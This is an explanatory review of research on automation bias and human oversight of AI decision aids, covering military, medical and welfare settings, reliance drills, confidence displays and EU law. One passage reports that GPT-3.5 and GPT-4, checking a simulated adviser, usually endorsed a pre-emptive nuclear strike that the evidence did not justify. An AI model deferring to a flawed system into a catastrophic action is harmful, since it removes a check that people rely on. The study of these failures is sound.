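None of these studies gave people much experience with a system that worked. A student's thesis experiment, based on Petrov's false alarm, gave 113 people a little of that experience in five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they saw 25 early-warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds, or about four seconds per indicator. They had to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

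Some participants had only the indicators. Others also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data, though the experimenter had written it. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI's assessments were reliable in all four crises for one group, but for another group it made a serious error in one crisis, rating the risk as very high when the situation was plainly not dangerous.

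In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI estimated a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first.

| Experience in the first four crises | Launched a nuclear strike in the fifth |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that failed once | 9.1% |
| AI that was reliable throughout | 31.4% |

Everyone with an AI received the same bad advice in the fifth crisis and could see the same evidence against it, and only their experience of the system differed. The experiment therefore tests premise 2 more directly than the descriptions of testing at West Point do, and it supports the premise. It also suggests that confidence can build up quickly, since four crises were enough. Premise 3 holds here too. Fewer than one in ten people without AI advice decided to launch, so most people could evidently see from the indicators that a strike was not justified.

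Seeing the AI fail once removed the effect. The group that had seen the failure launched about as often as people with no AI, and the AI's warning did not significantly change their estimates of the risk. They may have learned to check its advice against the indicators, or they may have started ignoring it. The results fit both explanations, because the warning was a false alarm and ignoring it was the right response. Distinguishing them would have required another test in which the AI correctly warned of an attack that the indicators made easy to miss. If the group ignored that warning too, the failure would have moved them from trusting the AI too much to trusting it too little.

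The sample is also small, at 113 participants. The percentages probably represent 11 launches among 35 people with the reliable AI, three among 34 with no AI and four among 44 with the AI that failed, so a few different decisions would have changed the percentages considerably. About two-thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. No group received the same assessment from a human adviser, so people might have deferred just as much to a general who had been right four times.

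The student also ran the task ten times in each condition with each of two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Neither launched a strike in the fifth crisis when it had no AI advice. After the reliable AI's warning, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four, so asking a second model to check the advising AI would not have been a dependable safeguard.

### Why field reports can look so different

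The Israeli experiments seem to contradict the press account that analysts in Gaza approved names from Lavender in about 20 seconds each. The Israeli military disputes that account, so the contradiction may be smaller than it seems, but the experimental findings and the press account could both be accurate.

Experience with the system is one likely reason for the difference. Participants in an experiment judge a few cases with an unfamiliar system, whereas the officers in the press account used Lavender day after day. In the nuclear simulation, people became much more willing to follow bad advice after only four good assessments, so weeks of good results could plausibly reduce an initial reluctance. The comparison between the experiments and the press account is only suggestive, because the participants and tasks were also very different.

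Participants in the experiments had no quota to fill, so they could reject a strike without a superior asking why the day's total was low. Kahn and colleagues also warn that standard procedures could lead personnel to trust an algorithm too much. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory, where researchers could order one group to approve targets quickly and see whether its members still caught the errors.

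The lack of real consequences could distort the results in either direction. Participants who know that no one will die may approve a strike too casually or dismiss a missile warning too easily. People who know that researchers are studying their decisions may also take more care than they would late at night, months into a war. Another reader of Schneier's post raised this last possibility after noticing that the paper mentions the 20-second approvals.

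The number of strikes can also rise greatly even when officers are reluctant to trust the system. Shereshevsky illustrates the difference in scale with a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose officers approve 80% of the targets that people find but, because they distrust the software, only 40% of those it proposes. They would approve 80 strikes a year under the old process and 7,300 under the new one. If even 2% of the approved strikes were mistakes, the number of mistakes would rise from about two a year to 146.

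## Training and interface design that keep people checking

Under the three premises, each system has a single level of perceived reliability, as if people trusted all its outputs equally. The usual reply is that trust can vary from case to case. A nurse could accept an early warning score when it is likely to be right and examine the patient herself when it is likely to be wrong. She could then use a very reliable system and still catch many of its errors.

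To choose which cases to check, a reviewer needs a signal, available before she decides, that separates likely errors from likely successes. Suppose a system is wrong in ten cases out of 100 and she has time to check 20. If a warning light marks 20 cases that include eight of the errors, she can catch up to eight. If the light comes on at random, the 20 marked cases will contain about two errors, and the light doesn't help her choose. Displaying "90% confident" beside every output doesn't help her choose either, even if the system is right 90% of the time.

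Even a good signal leaves some errors unmarked, because the system is sometimes confident when it is wrong. In the example, calibration reduces the unmarked errors from ten to two, which is a large improvement. Those two errors are among the other 80 cases, where the outputs are right 97.5% of the time. A reviewer with well-calibrated trust will rarely check these outputs, so the dilemma applies to them just as it did to the original 100.

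*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research showing that modern neural networks are often wrong when their confidence is high and right when it is low. A confidence score also usually depends on the same data as the output. When database queries in Allegheny County wrongly returned zeros, a confidence score calculated from those zeros would probably have looked normal. Similarly, the Patriot crew's IFF check failed because it repeated a test the software had already used. A signal from a separate source, such as a second sensor, is more likely to expose this kind of error.

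### Learning to read displayed confidence

Displaying a confidence figure is the quickest method for users, because they can read it in a second or two. But they have to learn what the figure means for a particular system.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can do this. In each of 50 rounds, 200 online participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They then judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they were correct. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

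| AI's typical confidence | Participants' correct judgements, first and last ten rounds | Wrong AI answers accepted, first and last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 73% when right, 27% when wrong | 62%, 86% | 48%, 18% |
| Overconfident: 88% when right, 50% when wrong | 55%, 87% | 62%, 19% |
| Reversed: 27% when right, 73% when wrong | 42%, 69% | 68%, 35% |

The overconfident AI misled people at first, but they learned to discount its confidence figures. People with an underconfident AI learned equally well. People shown reversed figures had much more difficulty. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of them still judged no more than 60% of answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15% of participants in the other groups.

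People could learn to read the overconfident AI because its confidence was still much higher when it was right than when it was wrong. If it had typically shown 88% confidence in both cases, no amount of practice would have helped. People can allow for a system whose confidence is too high everywhere, as long as it is still less confident in its errors than in its correct answers.

Learning from an AI's errors is also harder in most workplaces. An AI that is wrong half the time makes about 25 errors in 50 rounds, while one that is wrong 2% of the time would need about 1,250 cases to make as many. Users might also learn of an error months later or never. A child-welfare worker, for example, may never find out what happened in a family that nobody investigated.

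*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) notes that other results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and list displays of AI uncertainty among the measures with no clear effect on appropriate reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers, although it cites evidence that showing confidence scores improved medical diagnosis. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were less likely to accept wrong answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the exact phrase.

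Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) report a more favourable result in *Engaging with AI*. They asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then received one of six kinds of extra support. Answers became significantly more accurate in the group that saw the AI's confidence beside their own. But each group had only 18 people, so differences between the groups may be due to chance.

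The confidence an AI displays can also affect how confident people are in themselves. In an experiment in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the AI's displayed confidence and stayed there after the AI was removed. For most of them, this made their confidence a worse guide to their own accuracy. People also use their confidence to decide whether to take advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence before seeing the AI's recommendation reduced the odds of switching to a conflicting one by about 42%. A doctor whose confidence has drifted towards the software's is therefore less able to judge when to overrule it.

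### Explanations that make checking cheaper

People often accept a system's wrong answer as readily with an explanation as without one, even though explanations are supposed to expose mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) suspected that this was because checking the explanation often takes as much effort as doing the task, and they tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people.

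Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. Some participants also saw the AI's path through the maze, and this path crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In a maze of 50 by 50 squares, checking whether the path crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze, but in a 10 by 10 maze it saves little effort.

The drawn path made people less likely to accept wrong answers in the large mazes but had no clear effect in the small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, apparently because they were hard work to follow. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. Both findings fit the earlier rule for a single case, that checking is worthwhile if the expected benefit outweighs the effort. The drawn path made checking easier, and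 the larger bonus meant participants lost more by making a mistake.

In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people reject an answer when its error is obvious. The blue path is less useful as a design, because software that can color the path this way has already found the error and could reject the answer itself. The ordinary drawn path is more relevant to real systems, which usually cannot identify their own mistakes.

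Some professional tasks resemble the large mazes. A lawyer can open a cited judgment and check whether it contains the quoted passage much faster than she could find a suitable case. But no explanation can prove that a patient will deteriorate tomorrow, and a pathologist checking an estimate of tumour cells has to look at the tissue again. Explanations will save little checking in these medical tasks, and may look just as convincing when the answer is wrong.

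Explanations can increase people's confidence without helping them find errors. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, adding explanations to the AI's predictions raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, but accuracy was 48.8%, no better than with the predictions alone. Explanations also made Israeli military personnel less averse to AI recommendations, but this helps only if people can still recognise bad recommendations.

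The results on diabetes meals do not show which explanation format works best, because Chen and colleagues credit text explanations with improving accuracy in one part of their paper and visual explanations in another. The maze experiments suggest that, rather than comparing formats, designers would learn more by timing how long staff take to check an answer with and without the explanation. If the explanation saves no time, there is little reason to expect staff to check more.

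### Answering before seeing the advice

Another method makes people commit to an answer before they see the system's. This is one kind of *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. Other kinds delay the advice or require people to say why it might be wrong. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), these functions began in medicine and aviation with checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

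When people solved the alien-prescription puzzles described earlier without time pressure, answering first added three seconds per puzzle and cut the share of bad recommendations they adopted by five percentage points. Under time pressure, it added 14 seconds and cut that share by 15 points.

People who answer before seeing an AI's suggestion can still abandon a correct answer or keep a wrong one. All of Chen's participants answered alone first. On the questions the AI got wrong, they had given 203 correct answers and abandoned 94 of them (46%) after seeing its suggestion. On the questions it got right, they had given 481 wrong answers and kept 281 of them (58%). The pathologists who gave up correct estimates of tumour cells had also made their own estimates first.

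Forcing steps may also make people reject more advice, whether it is right or wrong. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), such steps led people to accept fewer wrong recommendations, but Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people also accepted fewer correct ones. Participants found the most effective versions frustrating, so an organisation that introduces these steps may have to stop staff from bypassing them.

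Forcing steps do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. If those people are also the most likely to accept advice without checking it, the steps may fail for the people who most need them.

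Raees and Papangelis count cognitive forcing and getting a second opinion among the measures with a positive influence. In 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed, people answered before seeing the AI's advice. Most of the evidence on other methods therefore comes from people who had already given their own answer, and those methods may work differently in a hospital where the AI's score appears as soon as a nurse opens the chart.

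Answering first also does little to prevent errors of omission. To catch a patient whom an early warning score has missed, a nurse would have to judge every patient before looking at the scores, but the hospital introduced the scores partly to spare her that work.

### Reflection machines and contrary evidence

A *reflection machine* is software that questions the person about a recommendation without offering an answer of its own. Haselager and colleagues (2024) proposed reflection machines for medicine, where they might ask a doctor why the system made its recommendation and what else could explain the symptoms, or point out that the patient is unusual. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend them mainly for strong automation bias, where people have seen contrary evidence but follow the system anyway.

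They also recommend showing people "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the output. A defeater can be a warning that the data may be unreliable, or evidence for a different conclusion. For example, if a system diagnoses condition A from a scan, the display might add blood results that are more typical of condition B.

Jovchevski and colleagues concede that staff could start answering the questions as mechanically as they approve recommendations. They suggest asking unpredictable follow-up questions, which a language model could generate from earlier answers. But they expect people and the software to adapt to each other over months of use, perhaps until the questions no longer challenge anyone. Too many defeaters could also overload staff or become another set of alerts to dismiss.

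Their case for these tools is mostly theoretical, and related experiments are not encouraging. In one of Chen's groups, AI-generated questions prompted people to reflect on the advice, but accuracy did not improve significantly. Chen and colleagues think the effort of answering may even have worsened performance. The psychiatric experiment also gives reason for doubt. Neither experiment tested the kind of reflection machine Haselager proposed, which tailors its questions to the case, so such a machine could still do better.

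A defeater, or reason to doubt a recommendation, gives users a clue about which recommendations are wrong if it appears only when the record contains contrary evidence, whereas a question shown beside every recommendation gives none. The defeater is most useful when that evidence comes from data the system did not use. If a diagnostic system has already given a patient's blood results their proper weight, showing them again could lead the doctor to reject a correct diagnosis.

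Asking questions only about doubtful cases also saves time. At two minutes per case, questions on all 100 cases would take three hours and 20 minutes, while questions on the 20 marked cases in the first example would take 40 minutes. However, a wrong output given with high confidence would then prompt no questions either.

### Reliance drills

All these methods may lose their effect as staff get used to them, and an organisation would not necessarily notice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test called a *reliance drill*, in which an investigator secretly puts a mistake into a system's advice and sees whether the user catches it. Many companies already run a similar test by sending their own staff fake scam emails.

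Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. An error inserted to test for overreliance must therefore be one the person would normally recognise, but not so obvious that anyone would see it. In their main example, an AI drafts doctors' replies to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small but important medical error inserted as a test. If a doctor tries to send that draft, the organisation tells her about the error. Doctors who keep failing may have to take a course, and failures across the whole staff may be a reason to change or remove the system.

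Altering one draft in a thousand is enough to measure how well a group catches errors, but not how well an individual does. A doctor who sends 20 of these emails a day for 220 days would receive about four altered drafts a year. Even if she noticed only 70% of the errors, she would have about a one in four chance of catching all four. A hospital with 100 doctors would have about 440 results a year, enough to estimate the group's average detection rate to within about five percentage points.

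Keeping doctors alert is harder. Suppose that checking a draft takes one minute and always reveals an error, that one draft in 1,000 contains a real error, and that the doctor would spend 20 minutes to avoid sending it. On average, checking a draft is then worth only 1.2 seconds of her time, far less than the minute it takes. Drills, in which errors are deliberately inserted into drafts, can make up the difference if missing one carries a penalty. With one inserted error per 1,000 drafts, the penalty would have to take up about 16 hours of her time, such as a two-day course. With one per 50 drafts, 49 minutes would be enough.

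These figures are invented, and a conscientious doctor would value avoiding a real error much more highly. But the figures show that drills must be frequent to change the behaviour of someone who weighs her time this way, unless the drills carry severe consequences rather than a mild warning.

People may respond more to changes in a system's reliability than to its average, as they did in the early flight simulations. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) draws on similar evidence to recommend that reviewers see inserted errors at varying rates. Inserting errors in bursts might therefore work better than inserting them at a steady rate. But the automation in those simulations missed between two and seven malfunctions every ten minutes, so the results do not show that four errors a year would keep a doctor alert.

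Frequent drills can harm patients if the inserted errors reach them. Suppose 10,000 drafts contain ten real errors, and drills add 200 more. If the drills raise the share of errors doctors catch from 20% to 70%, doctors send three real errors instead of eight, but they also try to send 60 of the inserted ones. If more than five of those reach patients, and all the errors are equally harmful, the drills do more harm than good. Hunter and colleagues suggest blocking outgoing emails during a drill and letting doctors suspend drills when a reply is urgent.

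No such safeguard would be good enough for a missile warning. Hunter and colleagues say that drills for nuclear command and control must take place only in a dedicated training environment, and apply the same rule to their example of military operators who receive threat alerts. People behave differently when they know an alarm cannot be real, so these drills would be safer but less informative.

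Drills can also damage justified trust. If 200 errors are inserted into drafts that contain ten real ones, about 95% of the errors are fake, and a doctor who does not know this will think the system is much worse than it is. Hunter and colleagues recommend explaining the purpose after each drill. They also warn that constant testing could make staff anxious or lead them to use chatbots their employer does not monitor.

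A doctor who rejects every draft would pass every drill, so the hospital also has to count the correct drafts she rejects. She might also learn to spot inserted errors but still miss most real ones. For example, a language model instructed to mislead its user can produce a false statement about a disease, while a database fault may put a plausible but wrong number in hundreds of files.

Hunter and colleagues propose a trial of drills meant to reduce overreliance, but they have not shown that the drills work. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 questions, some without AI, some with it, and some with it and one or two drills. The trial could show whether a drill improves performance within an hour, but not whether the effect lasts.

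### Warning people and letting them see failures

Warning people that a system makes mistakes takes only a minute or two before work begins. In a hiring experiment reported in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), such a warning was enough to increase checking. But people who are warned only that errors exist still have to work out where to look.

Showing people a failure may have a stronger effect than warning them. In the simulated nuclear crises described earlier, a single failure stopped most people from following the AI's later bad advice. But that experiment did not include a group that only received a warning, and the hiring experiment did not show people failures, so the two cannot establish which kind of training is better, or by how much.

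Exposure to failures can also make people trust a system too little, as Dietvorst's experiments on algorithm aversion showed. Raees and Papangelis list a poor first impression among the factors that make reliance less appropriate. A trainee who sees a system fail on her first morning may learn to distrust all of its outputs.

The choice of examples probably matters more than the number. Suppose nurses practise on 20 cases and an early warning score is wrong in five. The nurses learn when to doubt the score if all five patients have blood pressure that always runs low, but if the five have nothing in common, they learn only that it is often wrong. They also need to know how often the score fails on the ward, because a practice set with five failures in 20 may greatly exaggerate the problem.

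Such training works only for failures the hospital already knows about, and a software update may introduce new ones. Knowing when to doubt the score helps nurses only if they can recognise a deteriorating patient without it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regular practice without the system so that people keep such skills.

### What can work within seconds

Training takes time before the decision, while questions and forcing steps take time during it. This difference matters most to people like the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide. They could not have answered a series of questions in that time, but they could have used a confidence figure or a symbol showing that two sensors disagreed. Earlier practice with false missile tracks might have taught them how to respond to such a warning.

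A drawn path or highlighted passage may also work within seconds if the person can see at once whether it is right. Answering first took an extra 14 seconds per puzzle, which would fit into a five-minute review but use up most of a 20-second one. Reflection machines and long explanations take minutes. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that reflection machines are unsuitable for decisions made within seconds, but point out that armed forces can move some of the reflection to the planning stage. For instance, officers could decide in advance to hold fire when two sensors disagree, though this rule would sometimes delay the response to a real attack.

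Few of these methods clearly reduce both over-trust and unwarranted rejection. Forcing steps can reduce acceptance of both good and bad advice, and exposure to failures may do the same. Explanations that make checking easier are more promising, because people who had them in the large mazes accepted fewer wrong answers and gave more correct answers overall. Vasconcelos and colleagues found the accuracy gain in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation.

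Li and Steyvers's dot experiment showed the clearest improvement in both rejecting wrong answers and accepting correct ones. With the standard AI, the share of wrong answers that people accepted fell from 48% to 18%, while the share of correct answers they accepted rose from 72% to 90%. The task was artificial, and it supplied an informative signal and immediate feedback, which many workplaces lack. An organisation could provide some of that feedback by recording the system's confidence in each case and comparing a sample of cases with their outcomes. Staff could study the results between shifts, so this wouldn't slow their decisions.

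## Dividing decisions between people and systems, and what the law requires

Even with training and better displays, reviewers still have to judge every output the system produces. An organisation can also change what reviewers do by giving people and software different parts of a decision, sending people only the doubtful cases, having people and software judge each case separately, or checking a sample of decisions afterwards.

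### Splitting a task into parts

Zerilli and colleagues, who argued for the better-than-human standard, prefer to split a decision between people and software wherever possible. If a decision has four parts, people might decide three and leave the fourth to software that is nearly perfect at it. Nobody supervises the software's part, and the organisation may stop people from changing the result or even seeing it. At some borders, for example, electronic gates check passports while customs officers and sniffer dogs look for drugs.

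According to this proposal, people do stop checking reliable systems, but premise 3 is false for the software's part of the task because a nearly perfect system makes almost no errors for them to catch.

Few systems are that good, and small error rates add up across the parts of a decision. If software handles five parts and is right 99% of the time on each, it will get all five right in only about 95% of cases, assuming the errors are independent. Splitting the decision between people and software may even make software that is good but not nearly perfect more dangerous. Zerilli and colleagues concede that people neglect an automated task most when they have other work to do, and the split gives them other work.

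Some problems are also visible only to someone who sees the whole case. A traveller may have a valid passport and no drugs, but tell a story that doesn't match the stamps in the passport. An officer who both read the passport and talked to him might notice.

The EDPS uses the term "MABA-MABA trap", short for "men are better at, machines are better at", for the belief that people and machines will neatly complement each other. One of its examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing assumed that software could make routine adjustments to the aircraft's stabiliser while pilots dealt with anything more complicated. But the software sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and pilots with too little training struggled to override it. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

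Zerilli and colleagues also suggest that people and software hand some work back and forth so that people keep their skills. They think this is safe only where the two are about equally good at the task. People will therefore get the least practice at the tasks where the software most outperforms them, and will be least able to take over those tasks if the software fails.

Splitting a task between people and a system suits fast decisions because the organisation decides in advance who does what. Patriot's automatic mode divided the work this way, leaving ballistic missiles to the system. The division failed when the system misclassified something else as a missile, because that error gave the system a decision meant for people.

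### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Confidence-based routing divides cases, rather than tasks, between people and software. The software decides the cases it rates as clear, and people decide the rest. Anyone who uses this method also rejects premise 3, but only for the clear cases, because they assume that most errors worth catching are among the doubtful ones.

The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over the cases it cannot handle. The system may not detect that a case is unusual. Even when its output is very uncertain, it will carry on unless its designers have given it a way to stop and refer the case to a person. Fixed rules can help. For instance, welfare software could pass a claim to an official whenever the applicant's declared income conflicts with other records. Such a rule could catch an error even when the software gave its result a high confidence score.

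The New Zealand injury-claims system described earlier was designed to combine fixed rules with statistical scores. A claim had to be complete and match a known type of accident. A model based on 12 million earlier claims then estimated the chance that the claim should be accepted. The system accepted high-scoring claims immediately, and a second model approved some of the others if they were simple enough. The remaining claims went to staff because the software could not reject a claim.

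Routing changes the mix of cases that staff see. Suppose four claims in 100 deserve rejection. If the software accepted 80 of the others, staff would have to reject four of the remaining 20 instead of four of 100. Staff who saw only these claims might become more suspicious of claimants in general, and new employees would never learn what an ordinary claim looks like.

The best medical evidence on routing comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast-cancer screening in Sweden led by Kristina Lång. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the AI group, software gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

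| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, though some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. The AI group also had slightly fewer cancers appear between screenings, which is a useful measure of what screening missed. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial did show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse.

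These results are strong evidence that people can use such a system without weakening the overall safeguard. They are less informative about whether radiologists caught the software's mistakes, because the trial compared two complete procedures. The gain may have come from the marks on the images, the second reading of high-risk cases, or both. The trial also had a radiologist read every examination, so it does not show that software could safely clear the low-scoring ones alone.

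To find out whether the remaining reader was an effective check, a hospital would have to count how many of the cancers in low-scoring examinations she found. If she found hardly any, she would be adding little to the software in those cases, even though the procedure as a whole worked well.

### Two separate judgements

People who must answer before they see a system's advice, as in the experiments described earlier, can still change their answer afterwards. A stricter arrangement is to record the reviewer's and the system's judgements separately and send disagreements to another person. This is meant to make premise 2 false, because a reviewer who can't see the system's answer can't accept it to save effort.

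She may still make less effort because she knows the system is also checking. People often do this when they share a task with others, and researchers have found a similar effect when people share monitoring with automation. Judging separately also takes her as long as working without the system, so an organisation that adopted the software to save labour will be tempted to abandon the arrangement.

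The result depends heavily on how the third person settles disagreements. Suppose that in 1,000 yes-or-no cases a doctor makes 100 errors and a system makes 50, independently of each other. They will both be wrong in about five cases and disagree in about 140. If the third person always sides with the system, 50 errors will remain, the same number as the system would make alone. If that person settles 80% of the disagreements correctly, about 33 will remain.

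If the doctor and the system tend to fail on the same patients, both might be wrong in 30 cases instead of five. The arbiter would never see those 30, because the doctor and the system would agree on them. Separate judgement therefore works best when each side has evidence the other lacks. This is even more important in air defence, where a second operator looking at the same mistaken symbol would add little. The two operators could work at the same time, but there may be no time left for an arbiter.

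### Checking samples afterwards

Even if all three premises hold when a decision is made, people can still check it later in an audit. Auditors can spend an hour on a case that the original reviewer had to settle in 20 seconds, and they can see patterns across cases.

For a fair estimate, auditors have to include cases in which the system raised no alert and the person did nothing. A hospital that audits only its alerts will find false alarms but not the patients the system missed. Auditors should also judge each case before they see the system's output, or the output may mislead them as it misled the first reviewer.

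Auditors need large samples to find rare errors. If 1% of final decisions are wrong, an audit of 300 random cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. If 0.1% are wrong, the same chance requires about 3,000 cases. Auditors can improve their chances by sampling doubtful cases more heavily, but they still need to include some cases where the system was confident, since nobody looked at those closely the first time.

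An audit comes too late to prevent errors in the cases it examines. A welfare office can repay someone whose benefit it wrongly stopped, but a commander can't undo a strike. Good audit results may also reduce checking. If the press account of Lavender is accurate, the Israeli army relaxed its checks on individual names after it was satisfied with the results from a sample, even though sampling had measured the error rate without removing the errors.

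### Green's case against oversight rules

Governments have mostly relied on a simpler remedy, requiring a person to oversee the software. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data-protection law does. The others emphasised a person's discretion to override the software or required human involvement to be "meaningful".

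Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies require of them. They tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse, explanations can make them trust wrong recommendations more, and training doesn't eliminate automation bias. He also argues that ineffective oversight is worse than useless because it makes flawed software look safe enough to use. A legislature that would refuse to let an algorithm decide on its own may approve the same algorithm if a person has to sign the result.

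Some official guidance treats a low override rate as a sign that oversight is not meaningful, which can encourage overseers to override correct outputs. Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of cases and its overseers feel obliged to override 10% of its outputs to show independent judgment. Even if they caught every error, 8% of all decisions would be wrong overrides. Green responds that if an algorithm needs so many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

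One of Green's main examples is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court required a list of warnings about the software and said its score could inform a sentence but not determine it. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, since a score that never changes a sentence has no purpose. He overstates this slightly, because a score could be one of several factors and change the sentence in a few cases. But the court had no way to tell whether judges were giving the score the right weight.

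Oversight rules can also shift blame to people with little power over the system. After a facial recognition error led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the software companies and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation. The chief himself had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible because they had chosen to use it. The chief's figure is also a problem for premise 1, since the department was using a system he did not think reliable at all. Perhaps the department only wanted a cheap source of leads.

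Green would make the agency justify its choice in two stages. It would first have to show in writing that the algorithm was suitable for the decision. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate they became. For the rest, the agency would consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual circumstances. A trustworthy algorithm might make routine predictions almost alone, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot of discretion.

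If people were to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that they could do so. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public to find problems, then tests with the professionals who would use the system, and monitoring after it is introduced. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the agency's report and decide whether to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires this kind of city council approval for surveillance technology.

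This would test premise 2 for the particular system and staff, instead of assuming it is true or false. But the agency that wants the software would design the test, and a one-day experiment can't show how staff will behave after two years. Public review is also impractical for missile-warning software, because a government will want to keep the software's weaknesses secret. An independent inspector with access to the test results could partly replace public review.

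Green's view of human ability seems too pessimistic as a general rule. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County often corrected scores that were too low, though no one had formally shown that they could. His proposal allows for such cases, but the agency would have had to prove that its workers had this ability before relying on it.

### What else oversight is for

A person who catches few errors may still be useful in other ways. Someone has to answer for a decision, explain it to the person it affects, and reconsider it if that person produces new evidence. Staff who handle cases every day may also notice a system-wide fault. If benefit claims from one town suddenly start failing, an official who knows the town may suspect a broken database before statistical monitoring detects a problem.

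In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of oversight. In *real-time* oversight, a person such as a radiologist corrects an individual output. In *systemic* oversight, someone looks at many results over time and may retrain or redesign the system. In *compliance* oversight, an official enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's radiologist can therefore miss many of the software's errors while its safety officer discovers that the software has become less accurate since an update. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so the safety officer's work is effective only if someone acts on what she finds.

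Much of this is compatible with Green, who uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. He objects to relying on that person. A safety officer can study monthly results without anyone approving each output, and a right of appeal may work better if someone who played no part in the original decision hears the case.

Keeping a reviewer so that someone is responsible is harder to defend. It is reasonable to hold a doctor responsible for a diagnosis if she had the time, information and authority to change it. But if she had 20 seconds and her employer punished overriding the system, naming her as responsible mainly protects the people who set those conditions. In 2020, the British exams regulator's algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that an external advisory group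 had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, make a similar distinction based on what a person's input can change. A driver may only be able to accept or reject the single route a planner proposes, which they call *trivial monitoring*. She may instead choose from several finished routes, or work with the planner throughout, setting priorities and adding stops. Chiodo and colleagues think working together gives people the most influence and makes the result easier to explain, but also makes responsibility harder to assign, because the person and the system have both shaped the result. A rule that only requires a human in the loop does not distinguish between these arrangements.

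### What European law asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the best-known legal response to automation bias. It covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, credit, policing and medicine. The text, available on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand the output, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act identifies automation bias as a particular risk with systems that recommend decisions to people.

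The organisation that uses the system also has duties under Article 26. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them, according to the unofficial guide *EU AI Act human oversight*. The guide also recommends trying out explanations on the people who will use them, which goes beyond awareness and comes closer to testing.

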